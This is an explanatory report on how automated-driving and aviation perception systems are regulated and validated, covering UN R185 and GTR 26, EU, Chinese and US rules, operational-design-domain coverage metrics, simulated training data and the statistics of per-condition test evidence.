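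This was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained the approach to WP.29 at the March 2026 session, according to a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority can still refuse approval for inadequate coverage, which it determines by judging an argument.

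Even the list of things a car must respond to is unsettled. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Other experts pointed out that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a meeting in July. A manufacturer that trains a network to recognise animals therefore has to decide for itself which animals to include, and defend that choice in its safety case.

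Because no number of tests is specified, one country's authority could accept 50 test approaches with pedestrians at dusk as reasonable coverage where another would have asked for 5,000. Under the 1958 Agreement, the second country must normally recognise the first one's approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to those receiving an approval, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting it. Manufacturers could therefore have a reason to apply where assessors require the least testing.

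WP.29's remedy is a guidance and interpretation document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes its purpose as helping manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the requirements in the same way. The draft covers how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and run confirmatory tests, and when to report an occurrence. It is due for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, so R185 could be in force for about two months before the guidance is final. Some governments wanted to finish it sooner, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

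### Reporting after the car is on the road

The authority approves an argument instead of a measured threshold, so it needs to learn whether the argument holds in traffic. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three layers of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends.

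Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. The May 2026 amendment specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the dusk car hit the woman, investigators could see her come into view and check whether the network had enough time to detect her. They would also need the network's outputs, or an identical copy of the network to run the images through, to learn that it gave her a confidence score of 0.42, just under the threshold.

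Reports of this kind contain little information about near misses. If the car failed to detect the woman and she jumped back in time, nobody was hurt and no vehicle was towed, so the event might not reach a reporting threshold. AAMVA asked for public figures on near misses and traffic violations. These would help, but a manufacturer can count a near miss only if some part of the system detected it.

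The reports also need a measure of exposure. Consumer Reports argues that crash counts without the distance driven cannot support an informed judgment of safety. It also wants each report to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the system had asked a person to take over, and whether someone was assisting remotely. A claim about safety at dusk needs the distance driven at dusk, because ten crashes could come from 100,000 km of such driving or from 10 million km, and the manufacturer's total mileage would not show which.

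### The European Union and China

The table sets out where the main rules stand in October 2026.

| Rule | Vehicles covered | Position |
|---|---|---|
| R185 | Vehicles with an ADS at levels 3 to 5 | Objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Vehicles with an ADS | Adopted; each country decides how to put it into law |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force, with amendments consolidated to 24 March 2026 |
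| GB 44721:2026 (China) | Cars, buses and goods vehicles with a level 3 or 4 ADS | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
| US federal standards | Vehicles in general | No performance standard for an ADS yet |

The European Union had its own approval rules four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, and the European Commission amended it in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/481. It originally applied to vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a predefined parking facility. These limits simplify the ODD considerably. A developer can record every junction on a shuttle route at dusk, which is impossible for a car that may drive on any road in Europe.

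The original regulation also gave an indicative risk limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on European accident data. Manufacturers could use this limit or other measures they could justify. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than three years to reach that total, so no manufacturer can produce such evidence before approval.

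Turning the figure into a requirement for the camera also takes a derivation like the one for the dusk car. The figure is an average over all operation, so a dangerous rate at dusk could go unnoticed unless the authority asks for results by condition.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) to help authorities apply the regulation consistently. A second addendum, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), covers testing for type approval and the ODD. Approval authorities give weight to the centre's interpretation, but it is not law. The EU therefore already has the arrangement that WP.29 is now building, in which a binding text sets the duties and a separate document explains what evidence is good enough. According to Mondaq, the EU is expected to bring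 R185 into its own approval system shortly.

China has gone further in setting detailed national requirements. On 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notification, it published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the country's standards build on the GTR, adding more detailed technical requirements for levels 3 and 4 and rules on training and informing users to prevent misuse. For example, if the person in a level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the car must be able to change lanes to do so.

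Changing lanes requires perception to work in difficult conditions. If the system requested help because fog was closing in, for example, it must check the next lane through the same fog. A rule requiring the car only to brake in its own lane would demand less of the sensors, but it could leave the car stationary in fast traffic. The Chinese requirement therefore demands more of perception than its wording suggests, even though it does not mention a detection rate.

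### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, wipers and the gear display. None of these standards yet tests how well an ADS drives. An otherwise ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard even if its ADS cannot detect a pedestrian at dusk.

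A company needs federal permission to remove equipment that a standard requires. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of exemption. Special exemptions are for research, demonstrations and similar purposes. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA granted them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and in April 2025 it opened them to vehicles built in the United States. General exemptions allow sale or commercial service. An applicant for a general exemption can argue, among other grounds, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

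The general exemption has become the closest American equivalent to approval of an ODD. NHTSA found that fixed conditions did not suit systems whose ODDs change over a vehicle's life, so since June 2025 it has attached an operational authorisation to an exemption where it thinks this oversight is needed. A company might start with slow vehicles in a small district and later ask to include faster roads, and NHTSA can change the authorisation without reopening the exemption. The agency can therefore control where and how exempted vehicles operate, but only if they need an exemption for an unrelated reason, such as having no windscreen wipers. If two companies used the same perception network on the same streets and only one company's vehicle lacked wipers, only that company would need permission.

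The main federal control comes after deployment. Under a standing order first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving an ADS or a level 2 driver-assistance system, in which a person supervises the car while it steers, brakes and accelerates. NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025, and from then until the end of the year it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving level 2 systems. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The two crash totals cannot be compared, because far more cars have driver assistance and the notice does not give the distance driven with either type of system.

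### Tesla and reduced visibility

One investigation concerns the visibility conditions in which a camera system can work. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla cars equipped with the driver-assistance software sold as Full Self-Driving. The agency had identified four crashes in which a Tesla using the software entered an area of poor visibility, with causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

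NHTSA set out to examine whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This question is wider than whether the camera missed a particular object, because a system that cannot see through glare could still be acceptably safe if it detected the glare early enough to slow down and alert the driver. NHTSA also asked about similar crashes and any updates that might have changed the system's performance in these conditions.

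In March 2026, the press reported that NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. The agency's July 2026 notice on its automated-vehicle work does not mention the case, so it doesn't show whether NHTSA found a defect or closed the investigation.

The investigation shows the drawback of examining operating conditions only after cars are on the road. NHTSA cannot tell from four crashes how risky glare is unless it also knows how far the cars drove in it. Four crashes would mean one per 2.5 million km if the cars drove 10 million km in glare, but one per 250 million km if they drove a billion. Tesla would be better placed than the agency to estimate this distance. Under an approval system that required coverage of the ODD, the manufacturer would have had to produce evidence about glare before the first sale.

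However, R185 would not have required that evidence here. Tesla's software is a level 2 system, and Foretellix notes that such systems fall under a separate regulation, UN R171. The driver remains responsible for watching the road and is supposed to compensate when the camera cannot see. The stricter rules apply only once a manufacturer claims that the car can drive without this supervision, although the same network might be processing images with the same glare in both cases.

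### Objections to the safety case

The United States voted for GTR 26, and NHTSA must now decide how much of it to use. When NHTSA consulted on the draft in early 2026, industry, consumer advocates and state officials raised objections. They disagreed about who should judge a safety case but agreed on one of its weaknesses.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main American car-industry group, supported adopting the GTR and listed the changes it wanted before the United States applied it. American law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. The Alliance argued that the draft's comparison to a "competent and careful human driver" fails this test because the draft does not define the driver's performance or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports accepted the comparison as a general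 idea but also considered it insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and NHTSA can check.

At dusk, a careful driver might notice the woman from 30 m away or only from 15 m, depending on the street lighting and the driver's eyesight. A manufacturer could use either distance as its benchmark for a competent driver, but 15 m would be much easier to meet.

The Alliance also objected to requirements that no vehicle can always meet, such as the draft's statement that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". It preferred a rule against unreasonable risk because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. Its argument is strongest for learned perception, which will normally miss some objects. Taken literally, an absolute rule would make the first collision caused by missing a pedestrian a breach, even if the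 network had performed better than the approved safety case predicted. The draft acknowledged that causation is complicated, but the Alliance thought the requirement was still absolute.

Industry and its critics want opposite changes to the process requirements. The Alliance argued that the safety management system and safety case regulate how a company works rather than how a vehicle performs, which is what federal standards regulate. It said that process rules set no minimum level of safety and that a third-party reviewer adds another subjective opinion. It objected in particular to simulation rules that extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and to validation duties that don't define when a manufacturer has done enough. Consumer Reports also considered the safety case subjective, but concluded that NHTSA should require independent assessment, because a safety case that only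 the manufacturer judges is an "unreviewed self-attestation". AAMVA asked for third-party review, approval before deployment and public summaries that protect confidential information.

Neither side fully answers the other. The Alliance is right that two reviewers could disagree over whether 500 dusk scenarios are enough. But a reviewer who compares the test scenarios with the ODD may also find a factual gap, such as every pedestrian wearing light clothing, that the manufacturer can dispute or fix. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessor but has no measure of how much evidence that assessor should require.

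Regulators could also test perception directly. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to ensure that an automated vehicle can detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver, and another 20% somewhat supported it. Such a test would fit American law better than a safety case because it could give repeatable pass-or-fail results. But once the regulator published the test, developers could train for its particular pedestrians, distances and light levels, and passing would be little evidence of how a vehicle performs in other conditions.

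The Alliance saw little benefit in making ODD descriptions more specific than ISO 34503 does. It argued that manufacturers already have a reason to define an ODD precisely, since a loose definition increases the validation they must do. This incentive works only if somebody checks the validation. Otherwise, a self-certifying company could claim a broad ODD to gain a larger market, test a small part of it and skip validating the rest. AAMVA wanted stronger enforcement instead, and suggested that regulators consider a standard signal to show whether an ADS is engaged and inside its approved ODD. Police could use the signal at the roadside, provided that the car can detect the limits of its ODD.

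The reporting requirements drew objections about the number of reports they would produce. The Alliance warned that a threshold based on "medical attention" could cover a crash after which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that one based on towing could cover a crash that immobilises a car through minor sensor damage. It wanted the GTR's thresholds to match NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order. The Consumer Technology Association, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), similarly asked for reporting to be feasible and proportionate to the risk. Matching the two systems would avoid duplicate reports, but it would also reproduce the gap that Consumer Reports identified, unless NHTSA added distance driven and ODD status to its order.

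NHTSA has since treated the two ideas separately. In March 2026, it began work on performance requirements for an ADS, which it expects to issue as one or more federal standards. These must have objective requirements and objective test procedures, as the Alliance asked. So far, NHTSA is considering the safety case for non-binding guidance instead. It opened a consultation on future guidance on 31 July 2026, with comments open until July 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case, safety management systems and methods of verification among the possible chapters. The agency has not proposed independent review of safety cases as a condition of sale. Consumer Reports also urged it not to let a safety case replace compliance with the standards.

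## Coverage of the operational design domain

Aviation and vehicle authorities both want evidence that a developer's data and tests cover the ODD, but neither prescribes a formula for measuring coverage. Coverage is the degree to which data or tests represent the conditions, and combinations of conditions, in the ODD. Developers usually express it as the percentage of items in the ODD that they have tested. The same recordings can give 100% or 2%, depending on what counts as an item.

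### What developers count

Engineers use the word for four different counts:

- Coverage of conditions is the share of individual bands for which the developer has data. The runway camera's ODD has five attributes with four bands each, so it has 20 bands to cover.
- Coverage of combinations is the share of possible combinations that appear in the data, such as a low sun together with a wet runway.
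- Scenario coverage concerns events that unfold over time, such as a car cutting in or a shower crossing the approach path.
- Coverage of internal states is the share of the network's own possible activity that the tests produced, for example which of its units became active.

Individual conditions are the easiest to cover. Four approaches can include all 20 bands if each uses a different band of every attribute. But a developer who has recorded a low sun over a dry runway and a high sun over a wet one has covered each of those conditions without recording the glare from a low sun on a wet runway.

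Coverage of a network's internal states is the hardest kind to interpret. A network may represent two very different images in almost the same way, or two similar images very differently, so images spread evenly across the ODD may not be spread evenly across the network's internal states. Researchers have applied counts of combinations to hidden layers, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that others have criticised such uses of coverage in deep learning. Nobody can list the internal states that matter for finding a runway, so the percentage of states covered is hard to relate to the ODD.

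### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers everything in the ODD, and representative if each condition appears in the right proportion. EASA expects test data to have the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness, but its guidance does not define that level.

Correcting for the real proportions can change an average considerably. Suppose the developer of the runway camera collects the same number of images for every cell. A quarter of the images then show a low sun straight ahead, although perhaps only 2% of landings face one. If the network's recall is 80% in those images and 99% in the rest, its average recall is about 94% over the test set but would be about 98.6% in service.

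### Counting the runway camera's conditions

Dividing each of five attributes into four bands gives 4⁵, or 1,024, cells. The rule that distance must not exceed visibility removes the 64 cells in which visibility is below 3 km and the runway is at least 4 km away, leaving 960.

A developer who cannot test 960 cells can instead aim to cover every pair of bands. Five attributes form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of bands, which makes 160 pairs of bands. One approach contains ten of them, so the developer needs at least 16 approaches. Sixteen are enough if chosen as in the table below. The three numbers in each entry are the bands for sun position, precipitation and runway surface, numbered as in the camera's specification. For example, 4-1-2 means a low sun straight ahead, no precipitation and a wet surface.

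| Visibility | Runway 4 to 6 km away | 2 to 4 km | 1 to 2 km | 0.5 to 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 km | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| 3 to 5 km | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| 5 to 10 km | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| 10 km or more | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

Every band of each attribute is paired with every band of every other attribute exactly once. The top-left entry breaks the distance rule, but it also contains nine possible pairs. The developer needs to replace it with two combinations, one with the aircraft closer and one with better visibility, which brings the total to 17.

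*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this kind of coverage for groups of any size *t*:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Uᵗ is the set of all valid groups of *t* bands, and Dᵗ is the set of those groups that appear in the data D. If a developer's recordings contain 120 of the 159 valid pairs, pairwise coverage is about 75%. A related measure is the share of combinations in one data set that another lacks. If aircraft in service meet 120 pairs and the training data lack 30 of them, that share is 25%.

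Full pairwise coverage means that every two compatible bands appear together at least once in the data. If the network always fails when a low sun shines on a wet runway, the developer will see it fail. But the table contains that pair only once, at 1 to 2 km from the runway. At 4 to 6 km, the runway is only 26 to 39 pixels wide, and the network may fail to detect it in glare that causes no failure closer in. None of the 16 combinations would reveal this. The 16 combinations contain 160 of the 640 possible groups of three bands. Sixty-four well-chosen combinations could contain all 640, but would still miss three-quarters of the groups of four.

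Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where many faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. A network can also fail because several mild difficulties, such as haze, distance and a fairly low sun, add up. Pairwise tests are poorly suited to finding such failures.

### A method for larger domains

The number of cells grows quickly. One more attribute with four bands would give the runway camera 4,096. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method that shrinks the domain before counting it:

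1. Group related parameters, for example by merging the type and intensity of precipitation into one.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, while developers have to estimate others from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or pose no danger. Developers may also remove very unlikely ones, but only if the certification authority agrees.
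4. Divide each parameter into bands, making them narrower where the value has more influence on safety. The method calls this influence criticality.
5. Check every remaining combination. It counts as covered if at least one data point falls inside it, and coverage is sufficient only when it reaches 100%.

The last step also produces a list of missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

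Grouping attributes can hide a hazard. Merging precipitation and runway surface into one "wetness" attribute with four bands would cut the runway camera's cells from 1,024 to 256, but a wet runway under a clear sky, where glare occurs, might be grouped with other conditions in a wider band. Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily splitting such groups to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

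They tested the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its inputs are the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Because there were so few variables, they skipped the grouping step. They also divided each variable into bands of equal width, so the demonstration did not test sizing the bands by criticality.

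| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 bands) | 55,296,000 |
| Previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed reduced to one band each | 192,000 |
| Unreachable and harmless combinations removed | 76,416 |

One of the rules behind the last row comes from the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. The researchers define a conflict as a vertical gap below 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference from which a conflict is still possible is therefore:

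h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, this limit is 633 feet, and the method removes encounters with a larger difference. A second rule removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically.

The researchers then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but the rules discard more than two-thirds of those. Of the 76,416 combinations that the rules keep, the data covered 2,001 (2.62%). Each covered combination appeared about 300 times on average, so more data of the same kind would have added little coverage.

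Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude rule, but less so for the others. Most of the reduction came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level, so covering all 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. In addition, aircraft moving apart are safe only if the system gives sensible advice. If it wrongly told a descending pilot to climb back through the other aircraft's altitude, it would create a conflict, and no test in the reduced set could reveal this error.

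Covering a combination of conditions shows only that someone tested the system there, not that it behaved correctly. How many tests each combination needs is a separate statistical question.

### Coverage of driving scenarios

A car has to deal with events that unfold over time, which a table of conditions does not capture. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measured how well a collection of recorded events covers an ODD. They used HighD, which consists of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in.

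Their first measure uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "rear left lane". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the developer wants at least *n* of each, then:

Coverage(n) = [sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

With 18 tags, coverage was 100% at *n* = 10 but lower for larger values of *n*, because the rarest tag appeared only 12 times in one category. None of the tags describes weather or light, so a data set with no rainy days could also score 100%.

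The other three measures test whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings. Only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to a scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without new recordings. de Gelder and colleagues also counted the share of nearby vehicles that played a main role in some scenario. This reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 m ahead. It fell short at 15 m because the second vehicle ahead can be that close in a traffic jam, and no category gave that vehicle a main role. The last measure also checks that a vehicle belongs to a scenario for the whole time it is nearby, and its results were similar or slightly lower.

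A developer can therefore reach 100% coverage by choosing broad categories. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would account for every moment. They also distinguish coverage from completeness, by which they mean that the data have no missing details. Coverage could still be 100% if a recording were missing a motorcyclist's path.

The German research project VV Methods (2024), coordinated by Bosch and BMW, argues that a finite set of scenario types can give a "sufficiently complete" picture of an ODD. Developers check this by confirming that validation turns up no new types. The strength of this check depends on how much validation they do. If a type of event occurs once in 100,000 km on average, a 10,000 km validation drive has about a 90% chance of missing it.

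### Bands, labels and rare cells

Wide bands are easy to cover, but conditions can vary within them. The runway camera's lowest visibility band runs from 1 to 3 km, and a developer could cover it with images taken only at 2.9 km. Halving every band would increase the number of cells from 1,024 to 32,768, and coverage for a developer with one recording in each original cell would drop from 100% to about 3%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer justifies the bands. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) avoids the problem for light by evaluating the detection of people on a continuous scale of brightness instead of in a few categories.

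Labels can also put a recording in the wrong cell. Test tracks usually describe artificial rain by the setting on the equipment. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at one German facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. In their own experiments, they measured rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m. A sensor would experience the equivalent of 11.5 mm per hour along one path through the area and 8.3 mm per hour along another. The runway camera's limit is 10 mm per hour, so the first path would be outside its ODD and the second inside.

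Some cells hardly ever occur. If light snow, standing water and a low sun straight ahead occur together in one landing in a million, a developer who records 100 landings a day would wait 27 years on average to see that combination. Stefani and colleagues would allow developers to drop such combinations with the authority's consent. For a function that could cause a serious accident, the developer would still have to show that the cell is rare enough to ignore, and the weather records behind that estimate may not include the sun's position. The usual alternative is to create the images.

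### Filling cells with simulated images

A simulator can produce images of any listed condition and label them automatically, but a large number of images does not guarantee coverage. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) built a public data set of about 110,000 simulated runway images from five sources. Within each of three distance segments, they drew the aircraft's positions and angles evenly from the permitted ranges. They kept the weather ideal because some of the sources cannot show night or bad weather. Ideal weather suits the ODD they chose, but the images would fill at most 16 of the runway camera's 1,024 cells even if they included every sun position.

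In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured whether simulated images of a condition missing from the real training data improve detection in real images of that condition. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They trained others on 10,000 flight-simulator images, half of them night scenes, either alone or mixed with the real images. They tested all the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The scores below are average precision, which combines missed runways, false alarms and how well the boxes fit. A perfect score is 100.

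| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The simulated images nearly tripled the score at night, but the mixed-data detector still scored 23 points lower at night than by day. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the night images, because the detectors trained on them also had ten times as many images, from ten times as many airports. The published night results include no detector whose simulated training images showed only daytime.

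Simulated training images do not always help. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained in clear weather. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained on images from one flight simulator did well on that simulator's images but poorly on those from the other four sources.

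These experiments used simulation for training and then tested on other images. Filling a cell with simulated test images requires the stronger assumption that a network that passes in simulation will also pass in reality. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a detector for factory parts had a recall of 98.5% on simulated images and 75.5% on real ones. A certifier who saw only the first figure would expect 15 misses in 1,000 parts instead of 245. Results carried over better in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), where researchers recreated 53 simulated scenes inside a real car. The evaluations of the simulated and real images agreed 89% of the time. But a car's interior is a small space with few sources of light, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers consider lighting, shadows and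 sensor behaviour among the hardest things to simulate faithfully.

Agreement between a network's outputs on real and simulated images can also be misleading. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested three fixed networks on real driving images and on versions of the same scenes made by ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount, then mapped where the change fell to show which parts of the image the output depended on. Similarity in output or appearance was at most weakly related to similarity in these maps. A network might therefore find a simulated runway by its markings and the real one by the grass beside it, in which case the two outputs would no longer agree at an airport without grass.

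The researchers limit their findings to these networks and scenes, but the risk is a good reason for developers to report simulated and real coverage separately. Developers can check a simulator in cells where they have both real and simulated images. For the runway camera, they might compare real and simulated glare at 1 to 2 km before relying on simulated glare at 4 to 6 km. The check is weakest for the rarest cells, where they have no real images.

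## Performance figures for each operating condition

A cell counts as covered after a single test, but one test is weak evidence of how often a network fails there. A per-condition report gives the failure rate for each cell. Developers first define a trial (one image, or one whole approach) and a detection. They label every trial with its bands and sort the trials into cells. For each cell, they report the number of trials, the number of misses, and an interval showing how far chance could have moved the result.

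### What an average hides

Suppose the runway camera's developers extend its ODD to night landings and test it on 10,000 approaches. The network finds the runway in 9,900 of them, a recall of 99%.

| Approaches | Trials | Detected | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At night in rain | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,740 | 99.4% | 99.2% to 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% | 98.8% to 99.2% |

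Rainy nights make up 2% of the trials but 40% of the misses. When a pilot lands on a rainy night, there is a one-in-five chance that the network fails to mark the runway, which the overall detection rate of 99% doesn't show. More trials in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 99%. The overall rate would be the same even if the network missed half the runways on rainy nights, provided it missed none elsewhere.

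The report needs the counts as well as the percentages, because a percentage from a small sample is very uncertain. A network that finds 4 out of 5 runways has a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%.

### How many trials a cell needs

The simplest case is a cell in which the network misses nothing. If its true chance of a miss there is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants a network at the limit to pass by luck with a probability of no more than *a*:

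(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of error, n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 trials without a miss. At 95% confidence, n is approximately 3 divided by the miss rate. The same formula gives the figure of three billion failure-free hours for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

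"95% confidence" means that a network at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a network that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how good the network was expected to be before the test.

The runway camera has 1,024 cells, and the table shows what happens when every cell needs its own evidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials per cell | Trials in 1,024 cells | Trials per cell, corrected for 1,024 claims |
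|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,696 | 95 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 306,176 | 988 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 3.07 million | 9,923 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 30.7 million | 99,268 |

Dropping the 64 physically impossible cells saves only 6%. The camera in the dusk example may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100, so it would need 299 encounters without a miss for its one stated condition.

### One claim or 1,024

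The last column corrects for cells that pass by chance when many are tested. If the network were exactly at the limit in every cell, about 51 of the 1,024 cells would pass. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the accepted chance of error by the number of claims. With *a* = 0.05/1,024, the requirement at 1 in 1,000 rises to 9,923 trials per cell, or about 10.2 million in all. The chance that any bad cell passes is then at most 5%.

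Whether developers need this correction depends on what they do with the cells that fail. If they withdraw the whole claim when any cell fails, 2,995 trials per cell are enough, because a network with one bad cell passes only if that cell passes by luck. If they instead cut the failed cells from the ODD and keep the rest, they need either the correction or fresh trials in the cells they keep. Otherwise, a network performing at the limit in every cell would leave them with an ODD of about 51 cells that passed by luck, with no recorded failures.

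Requiring zero misses can also reject good networks. A network with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing in a single cell. To have a 95% chance of passing in all 1,024 cells, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 60 million, far below the limit.

### When there are misses

A more practical plan allows some misses and asks for more trials. If the network misses *k* runways in *n* trials, the upper limit on its miss rate is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would happen with probability *a*:

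Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = a, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* trials are misses. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 4,740 trials with one miss, 6,290 with two, or 16,960 with ten. Permitting ten misses requires almost six times as many trials as permitting none, but a network with a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 then passes about 76% of the time instead of 22%.

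The developer has to choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose a team plans to run 2,995 trials, sees one miss, and continues to 4,742 because one miss is acceptable at that number. A network at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Methods for testing in stages set stricter limits at each stage to compensate for the extra chances.

### Why 3,000 video frames are not 3,000 trials

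All these figures assume independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. An aircraft flying at 70 m per second takes about 29 seconds to close from 6 km to 4 km from the runway, and a camera taking ten images a second records about 286 images in that time. Eleven approaches would therefore yield more than 2,995 images, but these would show at most eleven different combinations of runway, weather and light.

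Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between results on two images from the same approach, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ρ = 0.1, the 3,146 images from eleven approaches are equivalent to about 107 independent trials. If the network misses nothing, they support a claim that the miss rate is below roughly 2.8%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to eleven trials, and the same result supports a claim of a miss rate below 24%. These figures are rough guides, because the formula strictly concerns the uncertainty of an average. If the data contain no misses, the developer also cannot use them to estimate how strongly misses cluster.

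Counting whole approaches avoids most of this. One approach passes through all four distance bands and can supply one trial to each, so 3.07 million trials would take about 767,000 approaches. An operator recording 100 landings a day would need 21 years, even if the weather were spread evenly across the cells.

Approaches to the same airport can be related too. If all 2,995 trials in a cell come from one airport, they are good evidence about that airport, but the strength of the evidence for airports the network has never seen depends on how many airports the developer visited.

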